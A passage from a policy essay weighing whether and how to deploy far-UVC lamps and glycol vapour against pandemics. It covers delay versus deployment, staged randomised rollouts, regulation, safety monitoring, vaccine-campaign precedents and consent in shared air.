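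This argument applies only partly to lamps that disinfect air. A building manager can switch off a lamp, but that will not undo any damage from years of exposure. Deaths in a pandemic that the lamps would have stopped are also irreversible, so both deploying the lamps and delaying them risk permanent harm.

The argument also depends on where the information comes from. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) point out in *Quasi-Option Value* that in Arrow and Fisher's model, information arrives with time whether or not development goes ahead. Researchers could, in time, produce better animal studies and eye measurements without deploying the lamps, but they cannot gather evidence about decades of human exposure unless people are exposed, as with chlorinated water.

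Research on medical decisions has extended the argument to treatments that can be withdrawn. *The option value of delay in health technology assessment* (2008) compares adopting a treatment without further research, delaying it until a trial has finished, and adopting it while running a trial. If adoption is irreversible, delay is better than adopting without research when the expected value of the trial's information exceeds the cost of the trial plus the harm to patients who go without the treatment. If adoption is reversible, running the trial alongside it may be best. The cost of reversal makes this option less attractive, because withdrawal is then less likely to be worthwhile and less beneficial when it happens. *Time and expected value of sample information wait for no patient* finds that accounting properly for time reduces the value of a trial and increases the losses from waiting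 for it.

In the illustrative country, the government could deploy the defence now and run the same five-year study. If the study found the hazard and everyone then removed the lamps, people would have been exposed for 5 years instead of 30. The expected saving is 10 per cent × 20 per cent × 75,000, or 1,500 deaths. This is most of the 1,800 deaths that waiting would prevent, and the country would avoid the 30,000 deaths that delay would cause in the hopeful case.

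That result depends on people removing the lamps, which may be optimistic. In his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*, David Collingridge described a dilemma. People can easily change a new technology before they know what harm it will do, but by the time they know, so much depends on it that change is slow and expensive. If there were only an even chance that the lamps would come down, the expected saving would fall from 1,500 deaths to 750.

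Lamps should be easier to abandon than Collingridge's dilemma suggests, because a building works just as well without them. But manufacturers would lobby to keep them, and schools might have spent less on ventilation in the meantime. Officials who had endorsed the lamps early, as the Public Health Service endorsed fluoridation, would be reluctant to admit a mistake.

### Precaution on both sides

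The precautionary principle is the best-known argument for demanding proof of safety first, but it has several versions. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted in 1992, says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage. The 1998 Wingspread Statement, written by scientists and campaigners, went further and put the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity.

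By analogy, the Rio version could support installing lamps, because a pandemic is a serious threat and uncertainty about when it will come would not justify inaction. The Wingspread version would require supporters to show that the lamps are safe. Strictly applied, it could block them for decades, because no study of a manageable size can rule out a small risk of harm that takes years to appear.

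The legal scholar Cass Sunstein's main objection is that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids every available choice. If a possible risk is enough to rule out lamps, the possible risk of an outbreak without them is enough to rule out doing nothing. In *Laws of Fear* (2005) he argued that the principle seems to give guidance only because people overlook some risks, especially risks they already live with. People notice a new device on a classroom ceiling far more than they notice seasonal influenza. Phillips and Goodman make the related criticism that requiring proof of harmlessness "merely reverses the default" and still bases the decision on what people don't know.

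A defender of precaution can reply that the two risks differ in who creates them. Influenza doesn't result from government policy, but a government that installs lamps is responsible for what they do, and the manufacturer knows more about them than the people exposed to them. This is a good reason to make manufacturers pay for studies and publish the results. It is a much weaker reason to ignore the harm from delay, because governments are also responsible for protecting people from epidemics. Someone who thought a death caused by a lamp was ten times as bad as one a lamp could have prevented would count the deaths avoided by the study as 18,000 instead of 1,800, and would still choose not to wait in the hopeful case.

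Sunstein accepted a narrower form of precaution, in which governments pay particular attention to the worst outcomes when nobody can estimate the probability of a catastrophe. This favours treating air if the worst plausible side effect is less serious than a pandemic that kills millions. That is likely for lamps in a few buildings, but less certain if an entire population is exposed to them from childhood.

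### Where the arithmetic can mislead

Several of the probabilities in the example are guesses, including the 10 per cent chance of an unknown hazard. One way to handle this is to calculate how likely the hazard would have to be for waiting to save more lives than it loses. In the hopeful case the threshold is 167 per cent, which is impossible, so the guess makes no difference. In the doubtful case it is about 0.6 per cent. If the chance of catastrophe is 0.1 per cent but the defence prevents only 2 per cent of the deaths from one and no ordinary deaths, the threshold is 5.6 per cent. Here the guess matters, because waiting is the better choice if the chance of the hazard is 10 per cent but not if it is 3 per cent.

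Working backwards still relies on other guesses, such as 3,000 deaths a year for 30 years. It also lets advocates choose inputs that produce the answer they want. In its draft for drug trials, the FDA asks companies to specify and justify their priors in advance, and to examine how the conclusion would change under others. It also describes sceptical priors, which make a large benefit harder to accept. A government could do the same for air treatment by publishing its assumptions before the trial results are released.

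Tiny chances of vast losses cause a different problem. Suppose the estimate includes not only the living but also 10 billion future people who would never exist if a pandemic destroyed civilisation. If the yearly chance of that is one in a million, and a defence would prevent a fifth of such losses, this adds 2,000 expected deaths to the toll of each year's delay, as much as the entire catastrophe term in the hopeful case. If the chance is one in 100 million, it adds only 20, and no forecaster can tell these two probabilities apart.

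The same reasoning works just as well against the defence. If lifelong exposure to ceiling lamps made everyone infertile, that would also mean the loss of 10 billion future people, so even a far-fetched, one-in-a-million chance of it amounts to an expected loss of 10,000. These risks deserve some weight, and engineered pandemics have a much clearer mechanism than mass infertility. But if adding or removing a one-in-a-million possibility changes the decision, the decision depends on a number that nobody can check. It is safer to do the calculation with and without such possibilities and report both results.

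Counting deaths also ignores the ages of the people who die. Respiratory infections mostly kill old people, while an unforeseen hazard might harm people exposed since childhood. If each death the defence prevents would have taken 5 years of life, and each death it causes takes 30, then in the hopeful case a five-year delay loses 150,000 years of life and the study saves 54,000. Waiting is still worse, but by a factor of less than 3 instead of nearly 17. A known hazard would also become a reason to stop, because 3,000 deaths a year would take 90,000 years of life, while the defence would save only 30,000. An engineered pathogen that killed mainly young people would strengthen the case for deployment again.

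People who take a drug accept the side effects because they hope to benefit, but lamps can expose some people mainly to protect others. A healthy child in a classroom might receive much of the exposure while the child's grandparents receive much of the protection, and someone with asthma could be harmed by ozone from the lamps. Montazerhodjat and Lo acknowledge that their method sometimes weighs small benefits for many patients against devastating consequences for a few, and that different groups see these trade-offs differently. A government could refuse any deployment that left an identifiable group worse off on average. Under that rule, lamps would be easier to justify in a care home's dining room, where the same residents face both the infections and the light, than in a primary school.

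## Deploying in stages, with monitoring and consent

Staged deployment means introducing a measure in steps, each depending on the results of the one before. A government can start with a few kinds of building, run equipment for only part of the year, or have permission lapse on a set date unless someone renews it. Staging can limit the harm from both mistakes and waiting, but only if someone collects the results and has the power to act on them.

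### Five policies

| Policy | What it assumes | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Run lamps everywhere now, under the strictest exposure limit | The limit protects children and sensitive people as well as workers | A slow harm reaches everyone, and no untreated group is left to reveal it |
| Begin where visits are brief | Short exposures stay small when added together | Staff receive a full day's dose, and most infections happen elsewhere |
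| Install now, switch on only in an outbreak | Someone detects the outbreak early | The pathogen has spread widely before anyone gives the order |
| Roll out in random order | Officials keep to the order they drew | Sites that are waiting get equipment early and stop being a comparison |
| Wait for Blueprint Biosecurity's research plan | Somebody pays for the trials, and they give clear answers | Years pass without protection, and slow harms are still unknown |

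Installing far-UVC lamps in every building would protect the most people soonest. Chamber tests suggest that lamps can clear microbes quickly even within the strictest exposure limit, ICNIRP's 23 mJ/cm² a day, but ICNIRP set that limit for workers. Treating every building would also leave researchers with no untreated buildings for comparison, just as they lost untreated water supplies when chlorination spread.

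In a briefing for an expert panel, FDA (2025) raised another concern about weak ultraviolet light. Microbes that survive a low dose can repair their DNA, so years of low doses could in theory favour strains that tolerate the light. This is a good reason to test surviving microbes from time to time, but not to expose people to more light.

### Starting where visits are brief

Lerner and colleagues rank the technologies by ceiling height and by how long people stay. They count a ceiling of 9 feet or less as low.

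| Room | First choice | Next choice |
|---|---|---|
| High ceiling, long stays | Upper-room UVC | Portable or home-made air filters |
| High ceiling, brief visits | Far-UVC | TEG or upper-room UVC |
| Low ceiling, long stays | Portable or home-made air filters | Better filters in the ducts |
| Low ceiling, brief visits | Far-UVC | TEG |
| Arena, brief visits | TEG | Better filters in the ducts |

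TEG comes first in arenas because portable filters would take up too much floor space and far-UVC lamps would block the view. It is also cheap, at about $1,000 for a dispenser that covers 10,000 square feet.

Doses of far-UVC from brief visits to different places add up. Suppose someone spends an hour a day on trains, half an hour in shops and 45 minutes in a café, and each place has just enough far-UVC to reach ICNIRP's limit of 23 mJ/cm² in eight hours. Their daily dose would be about 6.5 mJ/cm², a little over a quarter of the limit. Someone who works an eight-hour shift in the café would reach the limit.

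This policy also gives up some of the benefit, because a longer stay raises both the dose of light and the chance of catching a virus. Trains and stations may still be worth treating, because strangers mix there and can carry a virus into new schools and households.

Lerner and colleagues accept that wide use in such places could expose much of the population every day. They would still go ahead because adoption will take years, leaving time to study the combined exposure. That is reasonable if the research happens, but the policy does not require it.

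### Keeping lamps in reserve

Lamps that run only in an outbreak would expose people for months instead of decades. They would also last longer. FDA (2025) cleared a far-UVC ceiling lamp with a useful life of 10,000 hours, which is about 14 months of continuous running. Running the lamps less would also reduce damage to furnishings, because ultraviolet light fades fabrics and weakens plastics. A manufacturer quoted by Lerner and colleagues estimates that long exposure shortens the life of a plastic item by 10 per cent.

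Lamps kept in reserve, however, would still be off when the first infected person arrived. If cases double every three days, they multiply about a thousandfold in 30 days, and an engineered virus that spread before symptoms appeared could easily go unnoticed for that long. Unused lamps also don't prevent colds or influenza, and nobody learns how well they work or whether staff have maintained them.

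A compromise would be to run dimmable lamps every day within ICNIRP's limit and turn them up in an emergency towards the looser American limit for the eyes, about 160 mJ/cm². Someone would have to decide in advance who may turn them up and for how long.

### Drawing lots for the order

No country could equip all its schools at once, so some will have to wait whatever the policy. If officials choose the order by lottery, the schools still waiting become a fair comparison group. Statisticians call this a stepped-wedge trial when the schools switch over in several batches.

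Suppose a country has 600 schools with 400 pupils each and equips 200 schools a year. If every pupil has one respiratory infection per winter, there would be about 240,000 infections to compare in the first winter. Even if the correlation within each school is 0.1, the figure used earlier for much smaller groups, about 160,000 infections would give the trial an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 9 per cent reduction. None of the care-home trials came close to that. Counting so many infections reliably would be expensive, but absence records or swabs from a random sample of pupils could replace a full count.

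The design is much weaker at detecting slow harms, because by the third year every school has lamps. A government could use the same lottery to pick 100 schools that would go without lamps for ten years and get good filters instead. Their pupils would have some protection, and researchers would keep a comparison group that had not been exposed to far-UVC in school.

The main threat to this policy is that parents at the waiting schools will want lamps immediately if the first results look good. The trial would then lose its comparison group, as the Grand Rapids fluoridation trial lost Muskegon. Officials could reduce that risk by publishing the order and dates of installation before the first lamp goes in.

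### Waiting for the research plan

Blueprint Biosecurity published its plan in March 2025. An article in Works in Progress by a member of Blueprint's staff compares the plan's phases to those of drug trials. The first two would measure the doses needed in real rooms and fill the gaps in what scientists know about far-UVC's biological and chemical effects. The third would consist of cluster-randomised trials in real buildings.

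No lamp maker has much reason to pay for this, because its competitors would benefit equally from a good result. The trial phase seems to be at an early stage. *Request for feedback on FIR EOI far-UVC protocol*, an undated forum post, describes a plan to detect infections with nasal swabs. The plan was part of an expression of interest being prepared for a Blueprint programme called Far-UVC for Infection Reduction.

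Even with good trial results, adoption might be slow. Huang (2025), who studies how hospitals adopt decontamination equipment, warns in *Lighting The Way*, a commentary on Blueprint's plan, that hospitals underuse ultraviolet robots and hydrogen peroxide systems despite strong evidence that these reduce contamination. Huang blames fragmented regulation, hesitant buyers and a lack of long-term funding for upkeep. A country that waited for the trials and prepared nothing else could then face several more years of delay.

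Random order is the most useful of the five policies because it starts protecting people while producing the evidence that the others lack. It can be combined with the second policy by drawing lots among stations or clinics before moving on to schools.

### Speed and public confidence

The argument for patience is that catastrophic pandemics are rare, so having far-UVC lamps a year earlier is unlikely to matter, while a public that distrusts the lamps may refuse them for a generation. The worst engineered pathogens could appear during that time. A badly managed launch might also turn people against upper-room UV lamps, which have a much longer track record.

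The strength of this argument depends on how much time hurrying would save. Suppose a backlash would keep lamps out of buildings for 20 years, and each year of protection is worth the same. Hurrying to gain one year is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a backlash by less than 5 percentage points. If hurrying gains five years, it is worthwhile as long as the increase is less than 25 points. The argument is therefore strong against cutting a few months from a safety study, but weak against starting a careful programme before every trial has finished.

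Supporters of early deployment reply that people also die during delays, including from ordinary infections, and that some lessons come only from use. Engineers learn from installations which rooms suit lamps and how often staff unplug them. Inaction can also damage public confidence, because a government would have trouble explaining why it had kept a promising defence in storage during a deadly pandemic.

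### Who can demand evidence in the United States

The evidence a US seller must provide depends on the product and the seller's claims about it. The EPA regulates TEG as a pesticide when a company sells it to kill viruses in air, and normally must register the product before it goes on sale. In an emergency, the agency can allow a state to use an unregistered product.

EPA did this during the COVID-19 pandemic for a TEG product called Grignard Pure. It gave permission to Georgia and Tennessee on 14 January 2021, for indoor spaces where keeping distance was hard, and to Maryland, Nevada, Pennsylvania and Texas on 1 July. By then it had reviewed new data showing that less vapour was enough, and it lowered the approved rate of use. EPA concluded that the product could kill 98 per cent of the airborne virus, but warned that TEG might irritate sensitive people. The product's label required a sign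 at every entrance, and operators checked the vapour level by eye or with sensors.

EPA (2021) set Georgia's exemption to expire on 14 January 2022 and required a report by 14 June 2022. The exemption is a useful model for staged deployment because it combined a limited set of places, public notice, a dose that changed with the evidence and an end date. Its weak point is that the report was due five months after the exemption expired, too late to inform a renewal. The 98 per cent figure also refers to virus in the air, so it doesn't show how many infections the vapour prevented.

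Germ-killing lamps face a much lower barrier. The EPA treats them as devices because they work by physical means. Makers may not mislead buyers, but they don't have to register a lamp or submit safety data before selling it. Linder, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *FAR-UV Technology and Germicidal Ultraviolet (GUV) Energy*, suggest requiring both. They also recommend a federal assessment of the health risks and raise the possibility of a registry to track safety and effectiveness. Their review grew out of a meeting of 54 experts that Blueprint Biosecurity helped support.

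The FDA can require more, but mainly for medical products. A lamp counts as a medical device if its maker intends it to prevent or treat disease. The agency's general rules on radiation-emitting products also apply to other lamps, but they don't require approval before a school or nightclub installs one.

Even for medical lamps, the evidence can be limited. On 15 September 2025, the FDA cleared the Zener, a ceiling lamp for reducing bacteria in the air of medical facilities. Its maker had tested it on one bacterium and no viruses, and had done no clinical testing. The FDA found it substantially equivalent to an older air purifier that keeps its ultraviolet light inside a shielded box. Because the Zener shines into the room, the FDA relied on standard tests of its light and ozone to assess its safety.

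The lamp reduced the bacteria by a factor of about 54,000 within two hours in a room of 1,060 cubic feet. At a steady rate, that is 5.4 equivalent air changes an hour, close to the CDC's minimum of 5. The ozone limit was 50 ppb, far more than far-UVC lamps added in the classroom model of Carter and colleagues, so passing that test is little evidence of how years of exposure to a few parts per billion would affect people.

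The FDA asks for better evidence when a company says that its product prevents infections. It told its panel that laboratory tests on microbes are generally not enough for such a claim, and that it had not yet seen sufficient evidence that automated ultraviolet devices reduce infections in hospitals. In May 2026, the agency also objected to statements on the website of the equipment company Skytron (FDA, 2026). One was that the company's lamps disinfected "shadowed surfaces", though ultraviolet light reliably treats only the surfaces it reaches directly.

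A federal rule that took effect on 10 September 2026 does little for shared air. According to Healthcare Purchasing News' *FDA Classifies Whole-Room Microbial-Reduction Devices as Class II for Enhanced Regulation*, it covers machines that treat surfaces in empty rooms after cleaning, and requires safeguards against running them while anyone is inside. Makers of these machines must show results against the most resistant microbe they tested (Infection Control Today, 2026). As of late 2026, there still appears to be no approval body for most lamps that shine on people in ordinary buildings.

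There is also no standing arrangement for an emergency. During the COVID-19 pandemic the FDA let companies sell some new ultraviolet devices without the usual review, but that policy expired on 7 November 2023. The panel that met in December 2025 discussed what should replace it.

The European Union regulates workers' exposure and air-disinfecting chemicals more strictly than the United States. A 2006 directive on artificial light requires employers to assess their staff's exposure, keep it below limits based on ICNIRP's, and preserve the results for later reference. American employers face no equivalent national limit for ultraviolet light, because ACGIH's limits are only recommendations. European law also requires approval of the active substance before a company can sell a chemical that disinfects air, but it exempts methods that work purely by physical action, such as light. The 2006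 directive doesn't cover pupils or passengers, so Europe has a similar gap for the general public.

### Readings, records and stop rules

No regulator requires monitoring for most lamps, so whoever funds a programme would have to make it a condition of funding. The thresholds in this table are illustrative, but it is important that officials set the actual thresholds before the results arrive.

| What to record | What to compare it with | Rule set in advance |
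|---|---|---|
| Ozone | The same room in weeks with the lamps off | Dim the lamps if they add more than 5 ppb over a day, and switch them off above 10 |
| Fine particles | The same room in weeks with the lamps off | Add filtration if an increase lasts two weeks |
| Sore eyes, coughs, asthma attacks | Buildings with dummy lamps | Pause everywhere if the rate is half as high again and chance is an unlikely cause |
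| Each worker's dose of light | ICNIRP's limit | Dim the lamps or change the rota if anyone exceeds half the limit |
| Respiratory infections | Sites still waiting for lamps | End the programme if two winters of data rule out a 10 per cent reduction |

Measuring how much ozone the lamps add requires a comparison with the lamps off, because the outdoor level varies so much. In the classroom model, dim lamps added about 1.4 ppb at ordinary ventilation, so a rise of 5 ppb would suggest that the lamps are too bright or the room has too little fresh air. Tracking symptoms requires a comparison with dummy lamps, because people complain about exposures that haven't happened yet, as residents of Grand Rapids did before any fluoride had reached them.

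Irritation should be fairly easy to detect. If 5 per cent of staff normally have sore eyes in a given week, comparing about 430 people under working lamps with 430 under dummy lamps would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. But officials should choose only a few symptoms in advance to compare. If they compared 20 symptoms every month at the usual 5 per cent threshold, they could expect about one false alarm a month, and would soon start to ignore the alarms.

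A building manager can estimate a worker's dose from a map of the light in each room and the staff rota, then check the estimate with small sensors worn near the eyes. Records of these doses would be most valuable decades later. If doctors noticed an unusual eye disease in 2050, researchers would need to know who had worked under lamps in 2027, at what dose and for how long. Employers close and lose their files, so a public body should hold the records, with strict controls on access.

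If permission for the programme has an expiry date, someone has to justify continuing it. Without one, the lamps tend to stay installed because nobody is responsible for removing them. A three-year permission, with a report due six months before it ends, would avoid the mistake in Georgia's exemption. Nobody who sold or endorsed the lamps should judge that report. The Public Health Service had this conflict of interest with fluoridation, which it both endorsed and evaluated.

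A government is most likely to forget the rule about infections. If the lamps are harmless but ineffective, no injury will prompt an inquiry, and funding will continue.

### What surveillance caught in two vaccine campaigns

Two influenza vaccines show how fast monitoring can work once a measure is in wide use. In early 1976 a swine influenza virus infected soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, and killed one of them. American officials feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic and set out to vaccinate the whole country. The campaign started on 1 October and vaccinated about 45 million people in under eleven weeks.

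In November doctors in Minnesota began reporting Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis, in people who had recently been vaccinated. The government suspended the campaign on 16 December, and the pandemic never came. Later studies put the extra risk at about one case per 100,000 people vaccinated, or roughly 450 cases in all.

Doctors noticed such a small risk because Guillain-Barré syndrome is rare and striking, and it usually followed the injection within weeks. The syndrome normally affects one or two people in 100,000 a year, or about 0.1 to 0.2 per 100,000 in any six weeks. One extra case per 100,000 in that time is therefore five to ten times the usual number. People also knew the date of their injection, so investigators could see that cases clustered after it.

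Doctors took longer to suspect harm from Pandemrix, a vaccine against the 2009 influenza pandemic. About 31 million people in Europe received it, most of them in the autumn and winter of 2009–10. In August 2010 doctors in Sweden and Finland reported narcolepsy, a lasting disorder that causes sudden sleepiness, in vaccinated children and teenagers. Finland stopped using the vaccine that month. Finnish researchers later found 9 cases per 100,000 person-years among vaccinated people aged 4 to 19 and 0.7 among the unvaccinated, an extra risk of about one in 16,000.

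The narcolepsy signal appeared about ten months after the vaccination campaign began, when nearly everyone who would get the vaccine had already received it. Narcolepsy develops gradually, and families often take months to seek a diagnosis. Finland and Sweden had vaccinated a large share of their children and kept good national health records, which helped them see a pattern that other countries missed at first.

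Far-UVC or TEG could cause an equally large harm that neither system would detect. Suppose lamps added one case per 100,000 people a year to a common eye disease that already affects 300 per 100,000. In a country of 300 million, that would add 3,000 cases to the usual 900,000, an increase of a third of one per cent. If the total normally varied by 1 per cent, or 9,000 cases, from year to year, the increase would be hard to distinguish from that variation. Doctors would find no single case surprising, and patients would have no injection date to connect with their illness.

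Surveillance is therefore a good safeguard against a rare, distinctive illness that begins within weeks or months. It needs the untreated comparison sites and dose records to detect a slow rise in a common illness, and even these may not be enough.

In a review for the American health secretary, Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg criticised officials in the 1976 campaign for deciding in a single step both to make the vaccine and to use it, without saying what evidence would make them reconsider. Better surveillance could not have fixed this fault, but officials could have made the vaccine, stored it and waited to see whether the virus spread. It is also possible to make and store lamps before deciding whether to use them, although a stored lamp loses more of its value than a stored vaccine if the warning comes late.

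### Consent in shared air

People can refuse a vaccine, but everyone in a classroom shares the same air. An adult who dislikes the lamps in a cinema can stay away, while a pupil, a hospital patient or a prisoner usually can't. A sign at the entrance, like the ones for Grignard Pure, helps someone with asthma who can shop elsewhere, but it offers little choice to someone who needs the only clinic in town.

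Lerner and colleagues call for research on ethical questions, including whether entering a treated room amounts to consent when people have reasonable alternatives, and what would count as a reasonable alternative. They also ask whether a measure that helps most people is permissible if it predictably harms a few with sensitive skin or lungs. In their own recommendations, they aim to maximise the health of the whole population, and they acknowledge that people could legitimately object to this approach.

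In 2007, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British advisory body, proposed an "intervention ladder" that ranks public health policies by how much they restrict choice. Policies higher on the ladder need stronger justification.

| Rung, from least to most intrusive | Example for shared air |
|---|---|
| Do nothing, or only monitor | Count infections in schools |
| Provide information | Publish each building's ventilation rate |
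| Enable choice | Lend portable filters to classes that want them |
| Change the default | Run lamps unless the people in the room ask for them to be off |
| Offer incentives | Give owners a tax reduction for installing lamps |
| Use disincentives | Charge owners more if they don't install them |
| Restrict choice | Allow large events only in treated halls |
| Eliminate choice | Require lamps in every public building |

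The ladder is harder to apply to air than to food or smoking, because the owner of a building and the people inside it can be on different rungs. The owner can refuse a tax reduction, but once the owner accepts it, the employees have no choice, so for them the tax reduction can be nearly as intrusive as a legal requirement.

The Nuffield Council recommended that decisions about adding fluoride to water consider the balance of risks and benefits, whether a less intrusive measure could achieve the same result, and how much consent matters when harm is possible. It favoured local democratic decisions. By these tests, filters should usually come first because they expose nobody to light or chemicals. Lamps are easier to justify where filters would be too weak or too loud, and where a vote or an elected council has approved them.

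Unlike fluoride, treated air also protects other people, so anyone who refuses it for a whole room decides for everyone there. That weakens the case for giving each person a veto, but not the case for telling people what is in the air.

### The people with the highest exposure

Staff would have by far the highest exposure in places that customers visit briefly. Someone who works 40 hours a week in a bar receives 40 times as much light or vapour as a customer who comes in for an hour a week. Lerner and colleagues consider the risk acceptable for employees who know about it and have an adequate opportunity to reduce or avoid it. The second condition is hard to meet, because a bartender who objects may have to quit to avoid the exposure.

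An employer could give staff a more genuine choice by consulting them before buying anything, offering them another post without loss of pay, and leaving break rooms untreated. Ordinary spectacles block far-UVC, although light from the ceiling can get round the frame. Staff would need a respirator for similar protection against TEG vapour, so the right to move to another post matters more where an employer uses it.

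Blinded trials need a different kind of consent, because researchers can't tell people whether the lamp overhead works. Knowing would make their reports of sore eyes less reliable. Researchers can still say that the lamp might work, explain the known risks, and promise to share the result on a fixed date. Jersey City's water company and the Stevens Point council, by contrast, told residents nothing.

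### What is known about public acceptance

Lerner and colleagues found limited research on what the public thinks of far-UVC or TEG, too little to base important decisions on. They want to survey large, representative samples of Americans, and large samples of the people who would be most exposed, while lamps and dispensers gradually go into use.

The evidence on public acceptance is so far indirect. Lerner and colleagues report that upper-room lamps have been installed in buildings without a backlash and that audiences don't object to glycol fog at shows. Neither is strong evidence of how people would respond to a permanent programme. Most people never notice upper-room lamps, and concertgoers choose to attend, can see the fog and leave after a few hours. Lerner and colleagues expect that where people distrust institutions, some would avoid treated rooms or even damage the equipment, in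 which case a weaker technology that people left alone could prevent more infections.

Water fluoridation suggests that public support for a health measure can be weak, since many American cities voted against it even after officials had endorsed it for half a century. Voters might be more willing to accept a lamp that prevents influenza than something they have to swallow to prevent cavities, or less willing if they associate ultraviolet light with skin cancer.

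A useful survey would describe the uncertainty about long-term effects, because people who have heard only the benefits may withdraw their approval after the first negative news story. It would also ask about particular places, since a parent might accept a lamp in a railway station but not in a nursery. Lerner and colleagues want to know whether people prefer equipment that runs all the time or only after a suspected outbreak. If most people would accept it only in an outbreak, a government would have to weigh that preference against the weeks of protection lost by waiting.
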